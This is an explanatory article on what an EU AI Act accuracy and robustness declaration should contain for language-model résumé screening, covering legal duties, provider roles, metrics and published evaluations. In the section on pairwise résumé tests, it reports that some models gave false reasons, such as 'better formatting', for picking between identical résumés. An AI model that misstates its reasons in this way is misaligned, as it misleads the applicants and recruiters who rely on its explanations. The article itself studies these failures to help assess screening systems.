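# What a meaningful accuracy and robustness declaration looks like for a language model that screens job applicants

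## How language models screen applicants, and who must declare their accuracy

Applicant screening is the first sorting of the people who apply for a job. A recruiter or a recruiter's software reads each application and decides who goes on to the next stage, usually a closer review or a phone call. Employers have long used software for parts of this work, such as searching résumés for keywords. More recently, some employers and software vendors have started using large language models to read applications. These programs are trained on very large amounts of text and follow written instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and their makers did not build them specifically for hiring.

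In the European Union, software that screens job applicants counts as high-risk under the Artificial Intelligence Act, the EU's general law on AI. From 2 December 2027, its provider, meaning whoever places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name, must state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The statement is mainly for the deployer, the employer or agency that uses the software on its applicants. A full declaration gives the levels of accuracy, bias and robustness the deployer can expect, and the conditions under which those levels hold. Robustness is how steady the results remain when an irrelevant detail changes, or when the applicants differ from those in the provider's tests. The Act sets no numerical level for accuracy, bias or robustness.

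### From application to decision

Suppose a company advertises for a payroll accountant and 200 people apply. One applicant uploads a two-page résumé as a PDF. The software first extracts the text, but a two-column layout may come out with its lines interleaved, and a scanned page may come out empty. The software then builds the prompt by putting the text into a template that also holds the job description and the instructions to the model. In the simplest case, the instructions are to rate from 0 to 100 how well the candidate meets the requirements and to give two sentences of reasons.

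The model writes its reply one fragment at a time, picking each at random from a range of likely continuations. Unless the settings remove this randomness, the same résumé may score 72 on one run and 68 on the next. The software extracts the score and compares it with a threshold. If the threshold is 70, the software advances the applicant to a recruiter at 72, but at 68 it sends a rejection or ranks the application so low that nobody opens it.

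The screening system consists of the model version, prompt, settings, threshold and surrounding software, and a change in any of them can change who advances. The European Commission takes a similar view in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It would assess several AI components as one system if they jointly and materially influence a decision about a person, even if some would be exempt on their own. The passage concerns classification, but the same reasoning applies to accuracy. An accuracy figure for the model alone leaves out the text extraction, prompt and threshold, which also help determine whether an applicant advances.

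The prompt can ask the model for a yes or no instead of a score. The threshold then depends on how the model interprets "qualified", and the provider can change it only by rewording the prompt and testing again. With a score, the provider or the deployer can set the threshold directly. But a score of 70 doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance of any outcome, and if the model outputs round numbers more often than others, raising the threshold from 70 to 71 may exclude dozens of applicants at once.

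Other systems give the model two résumés and prompt it to pick the better candidate. The software then has to combine many of these comparisons into a ranking. Comparing every pair among the 200 applicants takes 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 calls to the model, so a system may compare only some pairs. The results can also be circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. The software then needs a rule for resolving the conflict, and that rule is also part of the screening system. Still other systems give the model a batch of résumés to rank, and the recruiter takes the top five or twenty.

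When a model gives a yes or no, or a score compared with a fixed threshold, the result for each application doesn't depend on the others. In a ranking, a résumé that makes the top five among weak competitors can miss it among strong ones, even though the model's assessment of it is the same. A provider that declares an accuracy figure therefore has to say which kind of output the figure describes. Real products may combine these outputs. The European Commission's leading example, a job-matching tool, produces numerical scores, a "top 5" list and labels such as "high fit" and "low fit".

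Recruiters in that example may override the tool, but its scores and rankings remain a primary input to their decisions. They can catch the error when the tool advances an unqualified applicant, but usually not when it scores a qualified one below the threshold, because they rarely see that application. Human review can also be limited in the Commission's other examples. Caseworkers at an employment agency rely heavily on the rankings to manage large volumes, and a background-check tool's "high risk" label can exclude an applicant before anyone opens the file, even though the process formally includes human review.

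### How many employers do this

Nobody has a reliable count of the employers who screen this way, least of all of those who use a general-purpose model without adapting it to hiring. Firms doing very different things will answer yes to a survey that asks whether a company "uses AI in recruitment". The Commission's draft groups tools that rank people with tools that write job descriptions, schedule interviews, acknowledge applications by email and check professional registers, all under recruitment. A vendor's customer list shows who bought a product but rarely which model it uses. A recruiter who pastes résumés into a chat assistant leaves no public record, and the employer may not know about it.

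Official documents do not show how common this kind of screening is. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, only lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. Any percentage in circulation is suspect until its author explains what counted as screening and whether anyone had adapted the model. However common the practice is, the provider must classify the system, and bring it into line with the rules if it is high-risk, before the first employer uses it.

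### Which systems fall under the duty

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 4(a), as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers AI systems "intended to be used for the recruitment or selection of natural persons", such as those used to filter applications and evaluate candidates. The European Commission justifies the entry on the grounds that recruitment is the main way into the labour market, and that employers and recruiters hold far more power and information than applicants.

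The draft reads the entry broadly, to cover any system that appreciably influences who gets the job, even if it does not make the final decision. Drawing up a shortlist or putting some applicants first is enough. The entry also covers selecting freelancers and apprentices. It does not cover tools that candidates use themselves to polish a CV or find suitable vacancies, as long as only the candidate sees the results.

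Article 6(3) of the Act exempts systems from the high-risk category if they do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, or if they check or improve work that people have already completed. In the Commission's view, converting file formats and confirming a bar membership number in an official register qualify, but producing suitability scores does not. The Commission also exempts a system that drafts a job description from tasks and skills a recruiter has already defined. If the system also evaluates CVs against that description and recommends candidates, it is high-risk.

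Systems that carry out profiling also cannot use the exemption. The Act borrows its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person and lists work performance first among them. Scoring a résumé for fitness to do a job appears to clearly meet this definition. The European Commission also states that a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement. Nearly every system that produces a score, a ranking or a yes or no on applicants will therefore need a declaration.

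### What the provider has to declare

Article 15(3) requires providers to declare the system's levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics in the accompanying instructions (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). It doesn't mention robustness or bias. Article 13, which sets out what the instructions must contain, covers both.

Article 13(3)(b)(ii), in the July 2026 consolidated text on the European Commission's page *Article 13*, requires the provider to state "the level of accuracy, including its metrics, robustness and cybersecurity". The provider must give both the level against which it tested and validated the system and the level that "can be expected". The test result covers applications the provider has already seen, while the expected level is a forecast about applications a deployer will receive, perhaps for other jobs and in another country. A provider can therefore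 report its test result honestly and still get the forecast badly wrong. The same point also requires the provider to name any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected level. For a language model, these could include a reworded prompt or a different mix of applicants.

Point (v) of the same list adds the system's performance for specific persons or groups, but only "when appropriate". In recruitment, it is hard to see when such figures would be inappropriate, since the Commission warns in its leading example of low rankings for candidates of a certain gender or with disabilities. To report results by group, providers must know which group each test applicant belongs to, but EU law specially protects data such as ethnic origin. The Act therefore allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and under strict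 safeguards. The 2026 amendment extends this permission to deployers of those systems.

Point (vi) covers specifications for the input data and information about the training and testing data sets, when appropriate. Article 13(3)(c) covers changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance. A vendor who lets each employer choose a threshold could use this item to state a permitted range, say 60 to 80, and give figures for several points within it. Article 13(2) requires all of this information to be concise, complete, correct and clear enough for a deployer to follow.

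None of these provisions sets a minimum. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, held consistently over the system's lifetime, which also means monitoring the system after release. Article 15(2) leaves the measurement of that level to benchmarks and methods whose development the Commission is to encourage. The wording is vague because the same article has to cover exam grading, credit scoring and border control as well as hiring. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, calls it inherently difficult to derive criteria that are both general and useful across so many techniques and uses.

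The provider chooses the metric, runs the test and judges whether the result is appropriate. No outside body checks a recruitment system's declaration before the system reaches the market, because providers assess their own conformity. The 2026 amendment lists the types of system for which independent assessment bodies can seek designation, and the only Annex III systems on the list are biometric. Market surveillance authorities can intervene once a system is on the market. New York City's law on automated hiring tools is narrower but stricter. It requires employers to have an independent auditor calculate specific bias figures and to publish them.

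### Who the provider is

According to the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* page, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name, whether for payment or free of charge. When a general-purpose model is used to screen résumés, the model's maker, the recruitment software vendor, and the employer might each fit this definition.

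The easiest case is a vendor that builds a screening product on someone else's model and sells it under its own name. The vendor is the provider and must make the declaration for the whole product. It depends on the model's maker for much of the information it needs. Article 25(4), in the amended text on the European Commission's page *Article 25*, requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

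An employer can also become a provider, sometimes without noticing. If its own staff connect a model to the applicant database, write a prompt and start screening, the employer has developed a system and put it into service. Even if a recruiter only types instructions into an existing chat assistant, the employer can become a provider under Article 25(1)(c). That provision covers anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system, expressly including general-purpose systems, so that it becomes high-risk. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reasons that the user of a general-purpose system determines its specific use and therefore defines its intended purpose in the regulatory sense. A small firm that asks a chat assistant to pick the ten best of its 200 applicants could then have to declare the system's accuracy to itself, as both provider and user.

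Employers will probably more often buy a finished screening product and adjust it. Under Article 25(1), the employer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the product, unless a contract allocates the duties otherwise, or if it makes a "substantial modification". It is unclear whether a rewritten prompt or a lower threshold counts as substantial. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) treats general-purpose systems as a particular challenge here, because their intended purpose and risk class can be hard to determine. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Whatever the legal answer, a new prompt or threshold can produce a system that the vendor never tested, and the vendor's figures may not hold for it. A vendor that wants its declaration to remain accurate after customers adjust the product should state which settings they may change.

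When someone else becomes the provider of a system, the first provider no longer holds that role for that specific system but must still help the new provider. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made this duty more specific. The first provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. Breaches of this duty, and of the duty to make a written agreement, can now lead to fines. An employer who has to measure a system built on another company's technology will probably find the information about known failures most useful.

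The first provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception may cover many of the cases that matter here. An employer who still uses such an assistant for screening becomes the provider and has no right to the documentation or the failure list.

### Assistants marketed for everything

Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, however, a system counts as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does "not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses". The Commission would look at everything from the terms of service to the sales materials, and would apply the rule above all where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the product's examples or positioning promote it.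 For example, a company could not avoid the rule by forbidding recruitment in its usage policy while showing a CV-ranking demonstration on its website.

For a general chat assistant, this could reverse the roles. If the assistant counts as high-risk from the start, its maker is the provider of a high-risk system. Article 25(1)(c) would then not make the employer a provider, because it applies only to systems outside the high-risk class. The employer would remain a deployer unless it rebranded or substantially modified the assistant. The draft does not state this consequence, but it follows from reading the two texts together. Who owes the declaration may therefore depend on how the maker advertises the assistant, even if the recruiter uses it in the same way.

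A maker in this position probably could not write a useful declaration. It knows the model well, but not the job, the prompt, the threshold or the applicants, and a screening system's accuracy depends on all of them. It could publish results for a few typical prompts, but a deployer with its own prompt would learn little from them. Excluding recruitment in every document and demonstration will often look cheaper to the maker. That puts the duty back on the employer, and if the exclusion is clear enough for the exception in Article 25(2), the employer gets no help with it. A vendor that builds a recruitment product, fixes the prompt and tests the result is best placed to produce meaningful accuracy figures.

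Who supervises a screening system also depends on who provides it. Under the amended Act, the AI Office, a body within the Commission, has exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the company or group that made the model, with some exceptions. National authorities supervise products that a vendor builds on another company's model. Two screening systems running on the same model may therefore have different supervisors, who do not yet have a common way to judge what accuracy is "appropriate".

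Paragraph 12 belongs to draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority, but it will still carry weight. The compliance firm Secure Privacy, in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), expects market surveillance authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a provider who departs from it will need to document its reasons. The Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year (EU AI Regulation Decoded, *Draft high-risk guidelines*, 2026). There was no sign of an adopted version by early December 2026.

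### Dates and missing standards

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems in regulated products such as machinery or medical devices have until 2 August 2028. The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that the extension gives businesses time to prepare without materially reducing the work, and leaves most of the Act's separate transparency duties in place from August 2026.

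Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly from that date on. A screening product launched in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without a declaration, as long as its design stayed the same. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Products built on language models seldom stay the same for long, because vendors replace the underlying model when a better or cheaper one comes out. A new model would presumably count as a significant change, but Article 111 gives no test for this.

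One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. In EU product law, a company that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. For accuracy, such a standard could tell providers how to choose a metric, how to test and how to report, which the Act itself does not. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. They missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026). The first harmonised standard under the Act came out in October 2026 and covers providers' quality management. The others were still in development, so there was none for accuracy, robustness or bias.

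The planned 18229 series, *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers accuracy and robustness. The German standards institute DIN lists an English draft of Part 2, "Accuracy and robustness", as prEN 18229-2:2026, with the date January 2027. A draft at this stage goes out for comment and can still change a good deal. A separate project for a Part 4, "Accuracy", began on 4 August 2026, which suggests that the committee means to take accuracy out of Part 2 and cover it separately. In August, DIN listed no draft of Part 4. That left sixteen months for drafting, public comment, voting and publication before providers of screening systems have to declare their figures.

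## Accuracy: what counts as a correct screening decision

In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for a group of similar jobs, and 200 of them are qualified. A screening system advances 160 of the qualified applicants and 80 of the 800 unqualified ones.

| | Advanced | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Unqualified | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

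Sensitivity, the share of qualified applicants the system advances, is 160/200 = 80%. Specificity, the share of unqualified applicants it rejects, is 720/800 = 90%. Precision, the share of advanced applicants who are qualified, is 160/240 = 67%. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is (160 + 720)/1,000 = 88%.

A system that rejected everyone would be right about all 800 unqualified applicants and score 80%, so 88% is less impressive than it sounds. A system could also reach 88% by advancing only 100 of the qualified applicants and 20 of the others, which makes 100 + 780 = 880 correct decisions. It would turn away 100 qualified people instead of 40, but a deployer who saw only the overall accuracy could not tell the two systems apart. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 85% for the original system, 74% for the stricter one and 50% for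 the one that rejects everyone. But it gives the two kinds of error equal weight, even though they harm different people.

The 40 qualified applicants whom the system rejects lose a chance at a job, and most will never find out why. The 80 unqualified applicants who advance mainly take up the employer's time, about 13 hours if a recruiter spends ten minutes on each. The employer also loses something when the system rejects qualified applicants, but it still has 160 others to choose from and may never notice. If it has few vacancies and many applicants, it has reason to raise the threshold, which usually improves precision but can lower sensitivity. A declared sensitivity therefore means little without the threshold and the specificity at that threshold.

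The AI Act lets the provider choose among these figures and, as CERRE points out in its 2025 paper, does not define accuracy. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission described accuracy broadly as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. CERRE recommends reporting several complementary metrics, chosen according to the risks of the particular use. In applicant screening, the most serious of these risks is wrongful rejection, so sensitivity is the most important figure to report.

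CERRE also cites an international standard that defines accuracy more narrowly, as the closeness of results to the true values or to "the values accepted as being true". The second half of that definition matters more for hiring, because nobody can look up which 200 of the 1,000 applicants are qualified. Someone has to decide by a procedure, called the reference standard, and every figure in the example depends on it. Providers and researchers have four main options for this procedure.

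### Recruiters' ratings

The most obvious reference standard is the judgement of the people who do the screening now. Recruiters and the system rate the same sample of applications, and the provider reports how closely their ratings agree. This measures how well the system could stand in for those recruiters.

*Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* (Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's scores with human scores, using 736 résumés that real applicants had submitted for 20 openings in project management, accounting, sales and engineering. Four raters scored each résumé from 1 to 5 on work experience, skills, education and certifications. The raters were students, but three industry experts rated 60 of the résumés as a check and gave very similar scores. GPT-4's scores correlated with the human averages at 0.57 for work experience, 0.41 for education, 0.38 for skills and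 0.34 for certifications. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 would mean they have no linear relationship.

The researchers then reviewed the cases where the scores differed by two points or more. In 415 instances, the raters and GPT-4 had applied different rules. For example, if a job required no certifications and a candidate had none, the raters gave a 3 for meeting the requirement and GPT-4 gave a 1. The researchers counted only 35 plain mistakes, including one where GPT-4 took the minimum requirement to be a high school diploma although the job description asked for a bachelor's degree. They also tried better prompts on 198 résumés with large differences. Step-by-step instructions with a sample rating raised the number of exact matches on certifications from 34 to 122. So agreement with recruiters partly measures whether the prompt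 explains the recruiters' conventions.

Recruiters also disagree with each other. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), three experienced annotators labelled 61 pairs of a job and a candidate profile as a match or not. All three agreed on 25 pairs, or 41%, compared with about 25% expected from coin tosses. This limits what any system can achieve. Even a system that always sided with the majority would match a single annotator on only about 80% of the pairs, on average. If a provider declares 95% agreement with one recruiter, the test may have contained mostly easy cases.

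The raters in the study by Vaishampayan and colleagues agreed with each other far more than the three annotators did. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.79, against 0.17 for the annotators. The data differed, but so did the preparation, since the student raters had met to settle how to rate candidates for each job description. A declaration that uses human ratings should therefore include who the raters were, what instructions they had and how often they agreed.

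Raters also need to decide before they see the system's answer. In *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026), a language model's labels matched 924 of 927 values that recruiters had recorded, or 99.7%. But the recruiters had seen the deployed system's prediction first and only had to confirm or change it. The paper discloses this and describes the result as operational consistency rather than blinded human accuracy, a qualification that a vendor could easily leave out of a sales brochure.

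Some researchers replace the recruiters with other language models. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) does this to imitate disagreement among recruiters, and its judge models agreed only to a limited extent. GPT-5.1 gave higher scores on average than GPT-5.2, so the same screening system could look better or worse depending on which judge the provider picked. A figure obtained this way measures how closely the system resembles another model, and a provider who calls it accuracy without further explanation is misleading the deployer.

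### Past hiring decisions

Employers keep records of whom they interviewed and hired, so past decisions are plentiful and easy to obtain. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) used roughly 10,000 pairs of real candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. It counted a candidate as successful if the employer had, for example, invited them to an on-site interview, made an offer or hired them. It compared nine general-purpose language models with Match Score, a product of Eightfold, the hiring software vendor where all four authors work.

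The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen successful candidate gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language models' AUCs were between 0.74 and 0.77, and Match Score's was 0.85. Because AUC covers all possible thresholds at once, an employer can't learn from it how many good applicants the system will reject at the threshold in use.

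Setting the threshold at each system's median score removed most of the gap. The F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.753 for Match Score and 0.749 for GPT-4.1. But a median threshold advances at least half of all applicants, far more than most employers could handle.

Match Score had an advantage in this test because Eightfold had trained it on earlier hiring data, which contained the same kind of decisions that the test treated as correct. The language models had no such training. The result suggests that Match Score is better at predicting what employers decide, but it can't show whether those decisions were good. Anzenberg and colleagues don't say whether recruiters could see the Match Score when they made the decisions used in the test. If they could, the score may have influenced the outcomes that later counted in its favour.

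A past rejection is also weak evidence that someone was unqualified. Another candidate may have got the job first, the position may have lost its funding, or the applicant may have withdrawn. Suppose the employer in the running example had time to interview only ten people, all from the 240 the system advances. With "interviewed" as the reference standard, the system's precision would be 10/240, or about 4%, even though 160 of the 240 are qualified. Past decisions also reflect past prejudices. If an employer has long avoided hiring women, a system that screens them out will look accurate when measured against those decisions.

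### Later job performance

Employers screen applicants to find people who will do the job well, so later job performance is the closest measure of what they want to know. Personnel psychologists call the correlation between a screening score and later job performance "predictive validity". To measure it, an employer records each applicant's score, hires some of the applicants, waits perhaps a year and then collects supervisors' ratings, sales figures or other results.

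An employer can't observe how rejected applicants would have done in the job, which computer scientists call the selective labels problem. Even if the employer in the running example hired all 240 advanced applicants, it would learn only that 160 of them could do the job, which is enough to calculate precision. Rejecting qualified people is the error that harms applicants most, but the employer would learn nothing about the 40 qualified people among the 760 it rejected, so it couldn't calculate sensitivity or specificity.

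The employer can fill part of this gap by advancing a random sample of the rejected applicants and asking recruiters to assess them without seeing the scores. These assessments have the same problems as other human ratings, but without them the employer would have no estimate of how many qualified applicants the system rejected. A random 100 of the 760 would contain about five qualified applicants. If the recruiters found exactly five, the 95% confidence interval for the share of qualified people among all those rejected would run from about 2% to 11%. The system would then have missed between 12 and 86 qualified applicants, and its sensitivity would lie in a wide range, from 65% to 93%.

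Hiring only high scorers also makes a score look less useful than it is. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but among professional players, who are nearly all tall, it tells you much less about who plays best. Psychologists call this restriction of range. Let R be the correlation between score and performance among all applicants, and let u be the standard deviation of the scores among those hired, divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. The correlation among those hired is then

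r = R·u / √(1 − R² + R²·u²)

Suppose R is 0.50 and the employer hires the 240 highest scorers out of 1,000. If the scores follow a normal distribution, u is about 0.49 and r drops to 0.27. Researchers can use the formula in reverse to estimate R from r. But this works only if score and performance have the same relationship across the whole range and the employer selected on the score alone, which isn't the case if it also used an interview between screening and hiring.

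As of December 2026, there seems to be no published study linking a general-purpose language model's résumé-screening scores to later job performance. The closest is *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026), which relates assessment scores from an AI hiring platform to whether new hires stayed with particular firms. Its diagnostics flag 47 of its 105 firm-specific estimates as weakly supported by the data. Retention also differs from performance, since an excellent employee may soon leave for a better offer.

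The evidence on human screeners is thin as well. A 2025 paper for the Academy of Management's annual meeting is titled *Resumes for Selection: Ubiquitous in Use but Little Evidence of Criterion Validity*. Its first study compared recruiters' résumé ratings with later performance and turnover for 40 nurse applicants in the United States and 204 sales applicants in China. Samples this small give imprecise estimates. With 40 people, a measured correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.56.

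These gaps make the legal test hard to apply. CERRE proposes that a high-risk system's accuracy is appropriate only if it at least matches that of the average human doing the same task, or of a better non-AI system if one is in common use. The comparison with recruiters is meaningless if their own ratings are the reference standard, because they are then right by definition. Using job performance as the standard instead requires a figure for recruiters' accuracy, and nobody has a reliable one.

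For tasks where the truth is unknown, CERRE's fallback is that the system should be accurate enough to avoid causing risks to its intended users or a subgroup of them, assessed case by case. In hiring, however, the users are recruiters and the people at risk are applicants. Even if we read the test to include applicants, it gives a provider no number to declare.

Data for this reference standard also arrives too late. The provider must make the declaration before the first employer uses the system, when no one it has screened has started work. By the time a year of performance data exists, the provider may have replaced the underlying model. A provider can't report predictive validity for a new product, though it could still be worth reporting in later versions of the declaration.

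### Résumé pairs with a known answer

Researchers can work around the lack of ground truth by writing the résumés themselves. If two résumés are equivalent except that one lists an extra qualification the job description asks for, that one is better, and no recruiter needs to judge them. Castleman, Shen and colleagues built a large test on this idea in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026).

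The researchers collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories from Greenhouse, a recruitment software company. Language models sorted the qualifications in each description into required and preferred ones and wrote a base résumé that met exactly the required ones. Weaker versions left out one, two or three randomly chosen required qualifications, and stronger versions added one, two or three preferred ones. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each produced a set of résumés, in case a model favoured its own writing. The researchers checked 80 pairs by hand, removed four with minor errors and filtered out all pairs whose texts differed by fewer than 120 characters.

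The model under test saw two résumés in random order and either picked one or abstained. Castleman and colleagues call the share of correct picks "criterion validity". Personnel psychologists use that term for the relationship between a score and an outcome such as job performance, which this test doesn't measure, so pairwise correctness is a safer name:

pairwise correctness = (1/|S|) · Σ 1[P(c⁺, c⁻) = c⁺]

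S is the set of pairs, c⁺ and c⁻ are the better and worse résumés in a pair, and P is the model's choice. The term in the sum is 1 if the model picks the better résumé and 0 if it picks the worse one or abstains, and the formula averages these terms over all pairs.

| Model | One difference | Two differences | Three differences | Share of errors that were abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% | 93% |
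| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% | 84% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% | 94% |

Where a cell gives a range, the lower figure comes from résumés written by Claude and the higher one from résumés written by Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4 thus did worse on its own résumés than on Gemini's. For GPT-4o-mini with two differences, the gap between the two sets was 16 points. If a provider uses only one model to write the test résumés, the resulting figure could depend a good deal on which model it chose.

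The column for one difference matters most in practice, because applicants for the same job often resemble each other. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many real decisions are between applicants about this similar. The nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But employers don't always use the newest or most expensive model, and GPT-4o-mini is the kind of cheap model a vendor might choose to read thousands of applications.

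GPT-4o-mini scored 50%, but 93% of its errors across the whole test were abstentions, so it was usually right when it did choose a candidate. If the software settled each abstention by coin toss, the 50% would rise to roughly 73%. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on pairs with one difference, but about two thirds of its errors across the test were picks of the worse candidate.

Castleman and colleagues argue that models should lean towards abstaining when the stakes are high, because a needless human review does less harm than a wrongful rejection. That is reasonable as long as somebody does the review. If the software has to produce a top 20, abstentions become ties, and a tie-breaking rule determines who makes the list. The declaration should state that rule, which the deployer may never have seen.

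The paper also tested whether models abstain from choosing between two applicants when they should. Each pair consisted of two differently worded copies of the same base résumé, each with a name, award or membership that signalled the applicant's race and gender. Since the qualifications were identical, the correct response was to abstain. Most models did so in fewer than 90% of these pairs, and the smaller open models did about as badly as random guessing or worse. Some models gave false reasons for their choice, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

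For software engineering jobs, Gemma 3 12B picked the better résumé in 96% of unequal pairs but abstained in only 37% of equal ones. Llama 3.3 70B picked the better résumé in only 72% of unequal pairs but abstained in 96% of equal ones. Either model would look excellent if its provider reported only the higher of its two scores.

Castleman and colleagues warn that a good result on the test is necessary but not sufficient for valid screening. A system that often misses clear differences between applicants is unfit for the job, but one that catches them all may still fail on subtler differences. In a real applicant pool, one payroll accountant may have eight years' experience and no certificate, while another has three years' experience and a certificate. The test leaves out such pairs because they have no known right answer. Its right answers also follow from the job description, whether or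 not the listed requirements matter to the work. If an employer demands a degree that makes no difference to the work, a system scores better by preferring graduates. Scores were somewhat lower for other occupations and for real people's résumés.

Experts don't always agree with even the "known" answers. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, used the same kind of construction for 14 jobs in India and asked 15 experts to check the intended order of the résumés. On average, the experts agreed with it 81% of the time. The paper also reports tests of four newer open models, which show why pairwise correctness can't replace sensitivity and specificity. MiniMax-M3 gave a résumé for a backend software engineer an average score of 72.0. Removing three required qualifications lowered the score to 59.5, and adding three preferred ones raised it to 81.2. The model ranked the versions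 correctly, but when it had to answer yes or no, it shortlisted every version every time.

The right threshold also varies between models. Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff on each model's 0-to-100 scale that best reproduced its own yes-or-no decisions. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A vendor that swapped one model for the other and left the threshold at 70 could drastically change who advances. Asking about each qualification separately didn't solve the problem either. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but MiniMax-M3 detected a missing required one in only 26% of cases, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A system that fails to detect missing requirements will tend to have low specificity.

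When Roy and colleagues showed the models two résumés at once, all four picked the stronger one significantly more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time when it came first. A provider should therefore run every pair in both orders, or at least randomise the order as Castleman and colleagues did.

If the product scores each application separately, the test should do the same. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates of known quality for 17 occupations and had small open models score them one at a time. They counted a pair of candidates as correctly ranked only if the stronger one got a strictly higher score. At their best prompt settings, the models ranked 55% to 78% of pairs correctly. Two simple keyword-matching methods got 48%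 and 49% right, and only two of the six language models clearly beat both.

### Systems that look fair because they cannot judge

A system that ignores qualifications can do very well in a bias audit. Suppose the employer in the running example replaced its screening system with a lottery that advanced 24% of applicants. On average, it would advance every group at the same rate. But it would advance only 48 of the 200 qualified applicants, along with 192 unqualified ones, for a sensitivity of 24% and a precision of 20%.

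In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025), an independent researcher, tested eight AI platforms for this problem, mostly free versions of well-known chat assistants. The models rated three fictitious résumés without names, written for a finance director, a human resources manager and a senior role in fraud prevention. Each résumé was rated for all three jobs. For the human resources job, the fast version of ChatGPT gave the matching résumé 83 points, the fraud résumé 61 and the finance résumé 24. The fast version of Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89.

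Webster used omega squared to estimate the share of the variation in ratings that comes from whether the résumé fits the job. The estimate was 0.79 for ChatGPT and 0.00 for Grok. Grok had appeared unbiased in a separate experiment on race and gender. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality", in which a model shows no bias because it cannot evaluate candidates at all.

Webster wrote two more applications for the finance director's job to find out what such models respond to instead. Both described people who had worked as waiters and baristas. One was an ordinary, well-written résumé, and the other was full of financial terms in absurd places, such as a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital cycles. The fast versions of ChatGPT and Gemini gave both very low scores. The financial terms explained nearly all the variation in the ratings from the fast version of Grok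 and the slow version of Mistral's Le Chat.

These tests were small and covered consumer products as they were in mid-2025. When each of the three original résumés was submitted only for its own job, all 13 model versions in the study, including Grok's, gave clearly different ratings to the strong, the good and the weak candidate. A provider who ran only that easy check would have missed the failure.

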